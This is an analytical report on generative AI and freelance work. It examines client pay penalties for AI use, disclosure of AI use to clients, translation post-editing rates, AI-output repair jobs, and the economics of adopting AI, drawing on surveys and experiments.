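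Freelancers' own accounts are gloomier. A Bangladeshi writer who used to be a graphic designer told Hasan that "the easier the work became, the more the pricing came down". Only three of the 30 interviewees described pressure on prices directly, and none said that using AI had lowered their own prices. One of the three said a client had justified a lower offer by saying that AI could do the job too. Hasan heard only the freelancers' side, and he treats the link between faster work and lower prices as an idea to test.

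In translation, many clients already ask for a discount when the freelancer corrects a machine's draft. Bureau Works' *AI and Economics in the Translations Industry* reports that AI is a standard tool for over 80% of the translation professionals it surveyed, but only a fraction have seen their income rise, and freelancers are under the most strain. Bureau Works sells translation software, so the finding about income runs against its commercial interest.

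Freelancers may lose more income from getting fewer orders than from lower fees. In a spring 2026 survey of about 300 Japanese illustrators, designers and other visual creators, 22% said AI had reduced their income over the past year. The most common reason was fewer orders from companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*.

Workers in general don't seem to use much of the time AI saves them to produce more. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a survey in which AI users estimated how their working time and output on particular tasks had changed since they began using it. The correlation between time saved and extra output was 0.008, practically zero. These are people's own estimates, and according to the paper, output should grow as they gain experience. Unlike salaried employees, freelancers earn nothing from the time they save unless they fill it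 with other paid work.

### Lower pay for people who use AI

Clients may also pay less because they think a freelancer who used AI deserves less. In *The AI Penalty* (2026), Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues report 13 studies in which 4,956 participants decided how much to pay workers and consistently paid less to those who had used AI. The result held across different tasks, kinds of worker, payment times and ways of asking the question. An earlier version, *The AI Penalization Effect* (2025), included freelancers among the workers. Most of the decisions were hypothetical, but the penalty also appeared when gig workers' real pay was at stake.

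Kim and colleagues attribute the penalty to participants' beliefs that the worker had made less effort and that less of the main idea or creative contribution had come from her. Participants' views of the quality of the work did not explain the penalty, so a client might pay less for a logo he likes just as much. The designer could show that a job took her ten hours and still receive less because AI had suggested the idea.

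Kim and colleagues also found that workers who kept creative control over the core of the task recovered most of the lost pay, and that contracts ruling out pay cuts gave some protection. Such contracts are more useful to employees than to freelancers. A freelance contract can protect the fee for the current job, but the freelancer has to agree a new fee for the next one.

The experiments are good evidence that the penalty exists, but a poor guide to its size in a freelance market. Unlike a participant in an experiment, a client who pays too little may lose a freelancer he wants to hire again. But competition could hurt the freelancer, because a client with sixty applicants can act on his opinion of AI and still find someone else to hire.

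Other experiments suggest that the reaction goes beyond wanting to save money. In the "money burning" game used in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), people gave up some of their own money to reduce the earnings of others who had used a language model for a task. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found in four experiments with 4,439 people that those who use AI at work expect others to judge them negatively, and that others do. That research is about colleagues and employers more than clients.

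*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a field experiment on a large online labour platform in which workers relied less on AI, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they used it. Some of them later scored the profiles of 20 other workers and were rewarded for correctly predicting who would do well. They gave lower scores to people who relied heavily on AI, even though they had just been through the same kind of assessment.

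### Whether to tell the client

A freelancer who expects a lower fee for using AI has a reason to hide it. Suppose the designer's client would pay $500 if he knew nothing about AI and $400 if he did. If she stays silent and he finds out, he refuses to pay at all. With a probability *p* that he finds out, silence earns her more on average when

(1 − *p*) × 500 > 400

or when the risk is below 20%. A client who might send her work for years makes silence riskier, because she could lose all the later jobs as well. The form of billing matters too. On a fixed fee she only has to say nothing about her hours, but on an hourly contract she would have to bill for time she hadn't worked.

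Most of the freelancers Hwang and colleagues interviewed thought AI was so common that mentioning it would be unnecessary or awkward, like telling a client which email program they use. They did not give fear as their reason for staying silent. Of the 41, 16 would tell a client only if asked, three would not tell at all, and eight would decide based on the project. Five told clients from the start, and another nine did so with a reassurance that they had kept control of the decisions and checked the results. That last approach fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that keeping creative control removes most of the penalty. Riedl, one of the researchers on those experiments, similarly advises employees in The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* to keep control of the core task and explain exactly what they did.

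In the research by Hwang and colleagues, nearly two thirds of freelancers thought that clients could recognise AI-assisted work most of the time, so they took a client's silence as consent. The 145 clients in a separate survey were less confident, rating their ability to detect AI at 3.1 out of 5. About 26% of clients expected freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 9% of freelancers said they would.

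Clear rules could close this gap. In the client survey, 81% encouraged at least some use of AI, including 39% who wanted freelancers to use it as much as possible, while 14% discouraged it altogether. Hwang and colleagues then showed clients' written policies to 100 other freelancers and asked what they would do under each one. The freelancers intended to follow the rules but often misunderstood them. They tended to think strict policies allowed more AI use than the clients meant, and generous policies less.

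Banning AI may leave clients knowing less about how freelancers do the work. Clients who prohibited AI expected freelancers to tell them if they broke the rule, but many freelancers saw the ban as a reason to say nothing, since telling the client would mean admitting misconduct. Freelancers were more willing to disclose their use of AI when the client's policy encouraged it, although most clients who allowed AI for some tasks didn't think disclosure was necessary.

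Unclear policies caused some of the confusion. Some clients wrote "no AI" but still allowed it for drafting or administration, and others asked freelancers to use common sense. Freelancers and clients also disagreed about what counts as a minor use. Freelancers considered AI-written emails minor, while clients considered them major if a customer would read them. Freelancers who had worked under an explicit AI policy before understood new ones better, so some confusion may fade with experience.

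Hwang and colleagues asked about permission and disclosure, not pay. A freelancer whose client allows AI no longer risks losing the contract for using it, but telling the client how much it helped could still give him a reason to ask for a lower fee. Disclosure is less risky if they have already agreed on a fixed price, at least until they negotiate the next job.

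## What are freelancers paid to check and repair machine output?

Translators have been correcting machine output for longer than most other freelancers, and agencies usually pay them 25% to 40% less per word for it than for translating from scratch. They also earn less per hour unless the machine's draft saves enough time to make up for the lower rate, which is hard to know in advance. Some freelancers who now repair AI-generated pictures and text have a similar problem, because clients expect a quick, cheap fix when the repair can take as long as starting again.

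### How post-editing works

Post-editing means correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. The translator usually sees the original and the machine's draft side by side, one sentence at a time. She checks whether they mean the same thing, then accepts, corrects or replaces the draft. In light post-editing, she fixes only what would mislead or confuse a reader. Full post-editing should produce a text as good as a human translation.

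Agencies were doing this long before ChatGPT. Jost Zetzsche, who writes about translation technology, dated its rise to around 2010 in the American Translators Association's *Rethinking Payments* (2016). He predicted that paying by the word would stop working for much of the industry, because new tools mixed machine suggestions into ordinary translation in ways nobody could measure. He wanted translators to charge by the project or by time, as lawyers do. In 2024, 87% of language companies in a trade association's survey still relied on per-word prices, according to a newsletter quoted by Stroman (2025), in *Will Pricing Models for Language Services Change?*

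### By the word, by the change or by the hour

Agencies that pay by the word for post-editing usually take 25% to 40% off the translator's normal rate, according to *In search of a fair MTPE pricing model* (Sakamoto and Bawa Mason, 2024). The French Society of Translators gives similar guidance, with full post-editing at 70% to 80% of the translation rate and light post-editing at as little as 30%.

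Agencies can also pay by the amount the translator changes, known as the edit distance. Software compares the machine's draft with the finished text and calculates

edit distance = (words inserted + deleted + replaced + moved) / words in the text

The rate per word rises with the result. An hourly rate avoids these calculations, but the client doesn't know the final price when ordering.

Sakamoto and Bawa Mason asked the heads of eight translation agencies about these methods in an online discussion in September 2022. All six who completed a questionnaire beforehand paid by the word, and some also used other methods. They considered hourly rates the least practical, because clients want a price in advance. Four agencies used edit distance. Three of them used it only with certain clients and not with their translators, which put two at risk of losing money. One participant complained that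 the tools don't account for "how long a linguist has had to actually sit and think", and said good translators refuse to work on those terms. Another worried that translators would make needless changes to earn more. The international trade association GALA gives the same warning in its *Guidelines for Dealing with Compensation Models*.

A sample of eight agencies is too small to show what the industry typically pays. The British agencies' association chose the participants, and Bawa Mason is a paid consultant for the association. But agencies have little reason to exaggerate how unfair their own pricing is, so their criticism of edit distance is fairly credible.

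The choice of method can greatly affect what a translator earns. In *Introducing MTPE Pricing in Translator Training* (Girletti and Lefer, 2024), 20 master's students in Belgium fully post-edited the same 196-word product description. Translating it from scratch would have paid €19.60 at the normal rate of €0.10 a word.

| Method | Rate | Average pay | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the word | €0.08 a word | €15.68 | Same for everyone |
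| By time | €0.50 a minute | €8.63 | €2 to €32.50 |
| By amount changed | €0.01 to €0.10 a word | €8.62 | €7.84 to €15.68 |

Payment by time gave the most to the slowest student, who took about 65 minutes. The software also recorded no time for sentences that students left unchanged, although they still had to read them. When pay depended on how much of the draft was changed, a student who altered 25% got €0.04 a word and one who altered 26% got €0.08, so rewording two more words could double her fee.

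Before seeing these results, 9 of 20 students thought payment by time was the fairest method. Afterwards, 10 of 15 preferred payment by the word. The teachers had chosen the rates, and the students might have answered differently if the hourly rate had been higher.

### When a fluent draft takes too long

A machine draft can read well and still contain errors. Suppose a translator charges €0.10 a word and translates 500 words an hour, so she earns €50 an hour. An agency sends her a machine translation of a 1,000-word leaflet for a blood-pressure monitor to correct at a 30% discount. Her fee drops from €100 to €70, so the agency is assuming the job will take 84 minutes instead of 120.

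The draft reads smoothly, but it has dropped the "not" from a safety warning and uses three different names for the same part. Because no clumsy wording marks these errors, she has to compare every sentence with the original, which takes an hour. She spends another 35 minutes checking terms and 15 making corrections, or 110 minutes in all. She changes 30 words, or 3% of the text. The table uses the students' rates for payment by amount changed.

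| | Time | Fee | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating from scratch | 120 minutes | €100 | €50 |
| Post-editing at a 30% discount | 110 minutes | €70 | €38 |
| Post-editing, paid by amount changed | 110 minutes | €40 | €22 |
| Post-editing at €50 an hour | 110 minutes | €92 | €50 |

With the discount, she saves ten minutes and loses €30. Paying her by the amount of text she changes is even worse for her, because restoring the "not" counts as one word even though it may be the most important correction in the leaflet. According to *Edit Distances and Their Applications to Downstream Tasks* (do Carmo and Kanojia, 2024), edit distance is a poor measure of correction work in general, but the belief that it reflects effort still influences what translators are paid.

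If post-editing raises a translator's speed by a share *g*, the per-word discount that leaves her hourly pay unchanged is

*d* = *g* / (1 + *g*)

In an experiment reported in *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019), translators worked on banking and finance texts. Using machine translation raised their speed from 585 to 934 words an hour (60%) from German into French, but only from 453 to 495 (9%) into Italian. They would earn the same per hour if their per-word rate were cut by 37% for French or about 8% for Italian. If the full rate were €0.10 a word, a 30% discount would raise hourly pay from €58 to €65 for French and cut it from €45 to €35 for Italian.

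Machine translation has improved a lot since 2019, so typical savings are probably larger now, but they may still be hard to predict. *DivEMT* (2022) found that the share of a draft that needed changing varied widely between languages and between individual translators. It also found that automatic quality scores, which an agency could check before setting a price, were a poor guide to the amount of editing. A standard discount will therefore be too large for some jobs and too small for others.

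### What agencies were paying in 2024

For *Lost in compensation*, Girletti and Lefer (2025) surveyed 176 freelance translators in Belgium and 194 in Switzerland between June 2024 and January 2025. About half of them offered post-editing, which means correcting machine translations. Belgian agencies paid an average of €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing, or 40% less. In 81% of the post-editing cases priced by the word, agencies also applied discounts through their translation software, typically for sentences that resemble earlier translations.

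Agencies in Belgium were already paying about €0.10 a word for translation in 2018, so the rate has fallen only through inflation. But a translator can lose income even if her rates stay the same, because an agency may give her more post-editing and less translation. Suppose she used to translate 100,000 words a year for €10,000. If half of those words become post-editing at €0.06, she earns €8,000 for the same number of words. She can earn more than before only if post-editing saves enough time and she can fill those hours with paid work.

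More than half of the projects that language companies handle now involve machine translation, according to the 2025 European Language Industry Survey, which Girletti and Lefer cite. Half of the companies said AI was hurting their business, either because clients were sending them less work or because of pressure on post-editing rates. In the 2024 edition, freelancers reported an overall fall in both prices and workload for the first time, but in another European survey that year, about 70% of 600 respondents reported stable or rising rates.

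Post-editing can pay well for fast translators. One agency head told Sakamoto and Bawa Mason that it had become easier to sell to translators because better drafts let them earn more than translating from scratch. The translation company Translated gives the example of Hanna in its *Fair Rate Policy*. She translates 600 words an hour for €24, and if better machine translation helps her do 900, she will earn €30. That is 25% more pay for 50% more words, so the company or its clients keep half of the gain. Another agency head warned that translators paid for speed stop researching unfamiliar terms, which is the checking that a fluent but wrong draft needs.

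### Fewer translation jobs than expected

Cheaper translation doesn't seem to have created enough demand to give translators in the United States more work overall. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, found that translator employment declined in areas where more people adopted Google Translate after its launch as a mobile app in 2010. In the full study, Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets. Their main result was supported by an instrumental variable analysis, which is meant to isolate differences in adoption that local demand for translators did not cause.

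Writing for Convoco, the researchers estimate that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have been added between 2010 and 2023 without widespread machine translation. This doesn't mean that 28,000 translators were dismissed. The researchers measured adoption by regional interest in Google Translate, which only roughly indicates whether firms used it in place of professionals.

The study covers translators' employment generally, but there is similar evidence for freelancers. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examined a large online labour platform when Google switched to neural machine translation in 2016–17. The number of human translation jobs fell, both across the platform and for individual translators, so the decline began years before ChatGPT. More recently, translators' share of all American employment has dropped almost 20% below its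 peak, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*.

Demand for people to check AI translations could offset some of this loss. In September 2025, Upwork reported that demand for translation had risen 29% in a month, and StaffingHub attributed the rise mainly to companies adding human oversight to AI-generated work. But a one-month rise could easily be temporary, and Siddiq and Zhang found that translators on Upwork lost ground over the year to March 2026.

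### Repairing AI pictures, text and code

Clients in other fields now hire freelancers to repair AI output too. The Guardian reported in 2026 that listings for this kind of work had risen by 87%. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, the figure comes from Freelancer.com's internal data for August 2025 to June 2026, and listings reached 10,760 worldwide. That implies an increase of about 5,000 from a starting figure of about 5,750. If 10,760 is the total for those eleven months, it is fairly small compared with Galdin and Silbert's sample of small coding jobs on the same website, which had about 1,400 posts a month, or more than 15,000 over a similar period.

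Freelancer.com counted listings with phrases such as "correct AI", "AI hallucination" and "AI error". Graphic design was the most common category, followed by video editing, proofreading and content writing. The count could include listings from companies that want a programmer to stop their chatbot inventing facts, and it would miss clients who ask for help with an AI-generated logo without mentioning AI. Some of the growth in these listings may reflect more clients mentioning AI.

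Upwork reported a 70% rise in such jobs over a year, and Fiverr said that searches for "AI cleanup" had grown more than twentyfold since 2023. Both figures suggest that demand is growing, though Fiverr's started from a low base because hardly anyone would have searched for the phrase in 2023. Neither figure shows what the jobs pay. Freelancers also can't count on winning these jobs, since the average project on Freelancer.com attracted 54 bids in 2025.

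Todd Van Linda, an illustrator in Florida, says a client offered him about $500 to repair 13 to 15 AI-generated pictures for a children's book and expected each to take about 15 minutes. At that speed, he would have earned more than $130 an hour, twice his usual $65. His usual rate would have allowed about half an hour per picture, and he turned the job down. Nathan McConnell, a multimedia editor, says he spent two to three hours on each card in an AI-generated tarot deck of about 100 images, correcting extra fingers and a figure with two left feet. If the children's book had taken as long per picture, Van Linda would have earned between $11 and $19 an hour.

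Some repairs are quicker. Al-Sibai's *Slop Squad* reports that Lisa Carstens, an illustrator in Spain who spends much of her time fixing AI-generated logos with fuzzy lines and garbled text, told NBC News that some need little work. But a freelancer has to inspect the file before she can tell how much work it needs, and a client who made the picture in a minute may not expect to pay for that. Slashdot's *Humans Are Being Hired to Make AI Slop Look Less Sloppy* reports that many freelancers told NBC this was not their ideal kind of work.

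These are a few cases that journalists selected, so they don't show what repair work typically pays. Van Linda stopped taking clean-up jobs in late 2025, and he says people unhappy with their AI pictures have since hired him to draw by hand instead.

### Does checking lower pay and erode skill?

Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that other freelancers are following the same path as translators. Clients use AI for routine work and hire freelancers to correct the results. Clients pay less for correction because they think almost anyone can do it. Freelancers who spend their days correcting get less practice at their craft, and when AI learns to correct its own work, they have neither the old skill nor a new one to sell. This workshop position paper offers little new evidence apart from a brief reference to Rajpal's as yet unpublished interviews.

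The evidence on pay partly supports him. Belgian agencies pay less per word for post-editing, and the experiments on AI and pay suggest people think AI-assisted work deserves less. But Girletti and Lefer found that Swiss freelancers working for direct clients charged an average of 94 Swiss francs an hour for post-editing, slightly more than the 90 francs they charged for revising a human translation. Swiss agencies that paid by the hour gave post-editors about 50 francs. Some clients evidently pay expert rates for checking machine output, and working through an agency may cost a freelancer more than switching to post-editing.

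Only 25 Swiss freelancers gave an hourly post-editing rate for direct clients, and only six gave one for agencies. The respondents had worked as translators for an average of 22 years, so beginners might not be able to charge as much. Clients may also pay for fewer hours of post-editing than of translation, which an hourly rate doesn't show.

Checking work can require more expertise than producing it. Rajpal points out that finding a plausible-looking bug in AI-written code can take a more senior programmer than writing the code would have. That should help experienced programmers charge more, if the client understands the risk. A client who doesn't may question a three-hour invoice for a two-line change.

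Rajpal's claim about skill is plausible but untested. Salaried staff can learn from colleagues and employer-funded training, but freelancers learn mostly through paid work. A writer who only corrects drafts gets little practice at deciding what an article should argue. May (2026), in *Design roles are changing*, makes a similar complaint about designers who now finish work instead of creating it. Neither Rajpal nor May measured whether anyone's skill had declined, and correcting drafts may also teach something. The risk is probably greatest for beginners, because a translator who has never learned to translate well is more likely to miss the dropped "not".

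Freelancers disagree about how soon AI will take over the repairs too. In the Guardian's report, the Australian writer and editor Kym Dunbar expected much of the work of making AI text sound human to disappear within five to ten years. A graphic designer in Spain thought AI would match her at logos and packaging within a year or two, while McConnell said AI still needed to be "babysat". In translation, agencies were still paying people to correct machine output about 15 years after post-editing became common. Repair work in other fields may not last as long, because AI is improving much faster now than machine translation did for most of that time.

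## Why do freelancers adopt tools they expect to shrink their market?

One freelancer's decision to use AI hardly affects what clients pay for logos or articles, but she can lose jobs if she refuses to use it. Each freelancer can therefore have good reason to adopt AI even when all of them would earn more if nobody did. Hasan calls this the adoption bind. His interviews show how freelancers could end up in this position, but not how many have. The bind would end if there were enough new work at the lower prices. Many freelancers also have simpler reasons for using AI, such as better results or fewer tedious tasks.

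### Thirty freelancers in Bangladesh

Hasan interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangla between May and August 2025, for 45 to 70 minutes each. All had completed at least three paid projects and earned more than $300. Eleven worked in design and media, nine in software, nine in marketing and writing, and one did small website and posting tasks. Twenty-five were students.

Of the 30, 21 used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 said both.

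| | Said AI was replacing freelance work | Did not say so |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 13 | 8 |
| Did not report using AI | 3 | 6 |

AI users were more likely than the others to say that AI was replacing work (62% against 33%), but with so few people the difference could be chance. People who talked about AI at length also had more opportunities to mention both that they used it and that it was replacing work.

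Most of the 16 thought AI would replace somebody else. Five expected it to replace beginners and people who don't update their skills. Three thought it would take over basic tasks such as banners, short essays and simple logos, and three pointed to other fields. One web developer, for example, thought AI was hurting designers and writers while demand for web work stayed high. The other five included themselves, talking about work that "we" used to do.

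For the 11 who placed the danger elsewhere, learning to use AI was a form of protection, but rivals and clients can learn the same tools. Hasan contrasts the Bangladeshi freelancers he studied with 54 American knowledge workers in workshops run by Woodruff and colleagues. The Americans expected AI to do menial work under human review and did not think it would disrupt their industries. The freelancers also expected AI to do menial work, but that work was part of what they sold.

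### The five-dollar logo

Sajjad Hossain, a student who had moved from graphic design to academic writing, said the freelancers he knew had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5. The rule had collapsed, he said, and people were now charging $1 to $3.

Hossain blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva. That order is plausible, since freelancers in the Philippines and Vietnam were already underbidding one another a decade earlier. AI may also have helped newcomers charge less, because a beginner who can generate a logo in minutes can afford to sell it for a dollar. The interviews can't show how much each cause contributed.

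Clients also used AI to argue for lower rates. Israt Jahan, who does search engine optimisation and social media marketing, said that when she asks clients why they have offered less, they reply, "I can do this with AI, too." A client can say this without having used a chatbot. Suppose he values a finished job at $100 and believes AI would give him a version worth $60 for almost nothing. He then has no reason to pay a freelancer more than $40. If the AI version would really be worth only $20, the freelancer could in principle charge up to $80, but she would first have to change his mind. Hasan concludes that exposure scores miss part of AI's effect, because clients' beliefs about what AI can do can lower the value of work.

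Only three participants described price pressure directly and four described new client expectations, so the study identifies a mechanism but doesn't show how often it operates. Hasan recruited mainly through personal networks and Facebook groups, and he interpreted the interviews alone. A language model first classified the 96 answers about AI, and he changed six of its classifications. The agreement he reports, 0.98 out of 1, measures how rarely he overruled the model and doesn't replace a check by a second human reader.

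Hasan suggests testing for the bind by checking whether the price offered for a given task falls as the task becomes faster to complete. Winning bids fell only slightly in Galdin and Silbert's records of small coding jobs, but those records end before the shift towards cheaper freelancers on Upwork became clear. Logo design and short-article writing may also have fared much worse than coding.

### A game with two freelancers

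An example with invented numbers shows the bind. Ana and Ben each do ten jobs a month at $10 a job, so each earns $100. If only Ana starts using AI, she delivers faster and wins 13 jobs. Ben is left with six, and one client does the job himself. If both use AI, each goes back to ten jobs, but clients now know the work is quick and pay only $8 a job, so each earns $80.

| | Ben doesn't use AI | Ben uses AI |
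|---|---|---|
| **Ana doesn't use AI** | Ana $100, Ben $100 | Ana $60, Ben $130 |
| **Ana uses AI** | Ana $130, Ben $60 | Ana $80, Ben $80 |

Suppose two freelancers, Ana and Ben, compete for the same work. If Ben doesn't use AI, Ana earns $130 with it and $100 without. If he does, she earns $80 with it and $60 without. She is better off using AI whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him. So they both adopt it, and each earns $20 less than when neither used it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Ana may foresee this outcome and still adopt AI, because if she alone held back, she would earn $60 instead of $80.

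The cost of learning to use AI tools reduces what Ana and Ben earn, but both still adopt them. If subscriptions and unpaid practice cost each of them the equivalent of $10 a month, they clear $70 each. They would adopt the tools at any monthly cost below $20.

Upwork (2026) combined a survey of 2,400 skilled American workers with records from its platform. Freelancers who used AI earned 34% more per hour on average than those who didn't, according to Allwork.Space's *Skilled freelancing jumps 36 as AI rewards expertise over routine work* (2026), though the difference varied sharply by type of work. A gap like this can exist even if AI has lowered freelancers' pay. In the game, once Ben uses AI, Ana earns $80 if she uses it too and $60 if she doesn't. She earns 33% more by using AI, but still a fifth less than she did before either of them had it. More experienced or better-paid freelancers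 may also have been more likely to take up AI.

Two of the game's assumptions are questionable. One is that only income matters. If AI cuts each job from an hour to half an hour, Ana earns $80 for five hours' work instead of $100 for ten. She is better off overall if she values each of the five hours she saves at more than $4. A student with exams coming up may well value them that highly, but a freelancer who needs the full $100 for rent is worse off. Eighteen of Hasan's participants supported their families fully or in part.

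The other assumption is that clients would go on paying $10 if neither freelancer used AI. Clients have the same tools, and some would do the work themselves or demand a discount anyway. Suppose that would have left Ana and Ben with $75 each. They are then better off using AI and making $80. The arrival of AI has still made them poorer, but their own decision to adopt it hasn't, and a pact to avoid it would cost them $5 each. Hasan's interviews include both newcomers undercutting established designers and clients citing AI to offer less. The main gap in his account is how much each contributes to the fall in price.

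Freelancers could also harm one another even if prices don't fall. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) models people handing over more and more of their work to AI. The results may improve at first, but past a certain level of adoption they get worse, because undetected errors spread while people lose the ability to spot them. Each person still saves effort by delegating, so adoption continues. If freelance work became less reliable overall, clients might buy less of it, even from careful freelancers.

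### When lower prices bring enough work

The game also holds the number of jobs nearly fixed. If lower prices attract enough new work, both freelancers gain. Suppose a freelancer does 12 jobs a month at $100 each and the price falls by 25%. At $75 she needs 16 jobs, a third more, to earn the same $1,200. In general, after a price cut of *d* she needs

*d* / (1 − *d*)

more jobs to keep her revenue level. The requirement rises steeply. When a $5 logo sells for $3, a designer has to sell 67% more of them, and at $1 she has to sell five times as many.

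Whether clients will buy that much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price drops by 1%. A price cut raises revenue if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1. With a constant elasticity of 1.5, the 25% cut brings 54% more jobs and 15% more revenue. With an elasticity of 0.5, it brings only 15% more jobs, and revenue drops by 13%.

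Newcomers share the new jobs, so the number of jobs has to grow more to keep everyone's revenue level. If rates fall by 25% and the number of freelancers grows by 10%, the number of jobs has to grow by 47%. A freelancer also needs time for the extra work. She can fit 16 jobs into the hours that 12 used to take only if AI saves at least a quarter of the time on each one, including the time she spends finding clients.

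In one part of Upwork's market, the increase in contracts seems to have far more than made up for lower pay per contract. Contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while average earnings per contract fell by 13%, according to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of platform data. A 15% rise in contracts would have offset that fall. With a 90% rise, total earnings in the category must have grown by about 65%. Individual freelancers may still have earned less. If the number of people doing this work doubled, average earnings per person fell by 17%. The growth may also have had little to do with lower prices, since much of this work hardly existed a few years ago and clients may have only recently discovered a need for it.

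For older kinds of work, 虎嗅网 also cites the data firm Vollna, which analysed more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found fewer posts in 11 of 12 main categories, including 32% fewer in writing and 20% fewer in translation. Where fees also fell, freelancers as a group had less work and were paid less for it. PYMNTS's *Digital Freelancers Find More Work and New Pressure on Pay* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of the amount of work, but not of pay.

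Freelance writers also have to compete with AI on price. A client who can draft a product description with AI for a few cents is unlikely to come back because a writer has cut her fee from $40 to $30. Lower fees are more likely to win new work where the client still needs a person, for example when a small firm can now afford an animated advertisement.

### The farmers' treadmill

In 1958, the American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described a similar situation among farmers as a treadmill. *Farmers as Price Takers* (Fulton, 2005) explains that no single farmer can influence the price of wheat, so a new method that lowers her costs raises her profit. Once many farmers have adopted the method, the larger harvest pushes the price down. The remaining farmers then have to adopt it too, or face a low price with high costs.

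Suppose wheat sells for $5 a bushel and costs $4 to grow. A new seed reduces the cost to $3, and the first farmers to plant it double their profit from $1 a bushel to $2. After most farmers have switched, the price drops to $4. Those with the new seed are back to a profit of $1, while those with the old seed make nothing and eventually give up. Then a better seed comes out and the process starts again.

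Fulton reports that the price of American corn, after inflation, fell by an average of 1.79% a year from 1913 to 2004, or about 80% in total. One reason is that people don't eat much more bread when it gets cheaper. Weltagrarbericht's *Historical Analysis of the Effectiveness of AKST Systems in Promoting Innovation*, part of an international assessment of farming knowledge and technology, also names this weak response of demand as a cause of the constant pressure on prices. World prices of meat, dairy products, fruit and vegetables held up much better between 1961 and 2002. Fulton suggests that people wanted more of these foods as they grew richer. The treadmill therefore depends on demand, as the freelancers' game does.

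Freelancers may be worse off than farmers in one respect, because their clients can use the same AI to do the work themselves, while a miller can't use new seed to grow his own wheat. Demand for freelancers can therefore fall while supply rises. But an illustrator with a recognisable style has some control over her price, whereas one farm's wheat is much like another's. Falling prices also don't necessarily ruin everyone. Fulton points out that farmers with low costs can still make a profit, and the farmers who stay take over the land of those who leave. Freelancers who stay could similarly pick up the clients of those who quit.

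The people who fall off a treadmill are not always the least capable. Black farmers made up 14% of American farm operators in 1920 and 4% in 1969. *King and Cochrane* (Hutchins and De Marinis, 2025) connects this decline to racial discrimination in policies on land, education and financial assistance, which made it harder for Black farmers to keep up. Nobody has shown anything comparable for AI and freelancers, but money and training affect who can keep up there too. In the survey by Imteyaz and colleagues, 11 of 71 freelancers mentioned the cost of AI tools as a problem.

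### Learning in order to survive

Imteyaz and colleagues also interviewed 20 of those freelancers for about an hour each. Nearly half of the 71 freelancers spent two to five hours a week learning new skills, and another quarter spent more than six. The researchers describe a shift from "learning as growth" to "learning as survival", in which freelancers study whatever will win the next contract and neglect skills that might help them build a career.

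One participant had to learn three project management programs, Monday.com, Trello and Basecamp, for three different clients, because no client would change its subscription to suit a freelancer. Another learned web scraping, the automatic collection of data from websites, because so many clients asked for it. A digital marketer was still mastering Google Ads when TikTok Ads appeared, and she worried that her skills would be obsolete before she had finished learning them.

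The AI tools that help freelancers catch up also help their rivals. Imteyaz and colleagues asked 71 freelancers how AI had affected their work. The most common answer, given by 33, was tougher competition, while 30 said AI helped them learn. One freelancer wrote that beginners can now do work that used to need deep expertise, and that this sometimes lowers rates.

Clients may not notice a freelancer's new skills. Someone who learns a programming language from ChatGPT has no certificate and no teacher to vouch for her, a problem that Imteyaz and colleagues call "invisible competencies". Some of their participants paid for formal courses mainly to get the certificate. Many also avoided using unfamiliar skills on paid jobs, where a mistake could damage their ratings. In the game, course fees make adopting AI more expensive, and skills that go unnoticed or unused shrink the advantage of being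 first.

The evidence that AI caused a shift towards survival is fairly weak. The study has no measurements from before generative AI, and long before ChatGPT, freelancers were learning whichever software their clients used. The sample also includes only AI users, so it can't show what happened to freelancers who avoided AI. Rajpal, who also worked on this study, goes further and argues that falling pay and hurried learning reinforce each other. A writer who earns less per article has less time to study, and her shallower skills then make it harder to charge more. This is plausible, but confirming it would require following the same freelancers for several years.

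### How many freelancers use AI?

About three quarters of freelancers say they use AI, but the largest figures come from companies with an interest in the answer.

| Source | Who ran the survey | Group | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBO Partners, 2025 | A company that serves independent workers and their clients | American independent workers | 74% |
| Fiverr, 2025 | A freelance platform | Freelancers | 76% |
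| Hasan, 2025 | A university researcher | 30 Bangladeshi freelancers | 70% |
| GenAI Adoption Tracker, May 2026 | Academic and Federal Reserve economists | Employed American adults | 45% |

MBO Partners' *Independents Rewrite the Playbook Using Generative AI* reports that the share of independent workers using generative AI rose from barely a third in 2023 to 65% in 2024 and 74% in 2025, though only a quarter used it frequently. Fiverr's *Freelancing & Future of Work Statistics* gives a figure very similar to the 74%, and Hwang and colleagues found that 79% of the freelancers they studied used generative AI.

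The tracker's figure is much lower. In its nationally representative survey, 45.2% of respondents had used generative AI for their jobs, up from 40.7% six months earlier (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). MBO Partners' *Why Independent Professionals Are Leading the Way in AI Adoption* (2025) puts use among traditional employees at 69%, only five percentage points below its figure for independent workers. Its questions or sample apparently produce higher figures than the national survey does, and that probably affects its estimate for independent workers too. Comparing that estimate with the tracker's figure would therefore probably exaggerate freelancers' lead.

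Some of that lead may come from the kind of work freelancers do, because writing and design suit AI better than driving or nursing. But occupation doesn't fully determine who uses AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues, who run the national survey, found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) that in most occupations, fewer than half of workers used generative AI. People doing very similar work made different choices, which is evidence against the idea that competition forces everyone to adopt it. However, the survey covers workers in general, and most employees don't bid against one another for each task.

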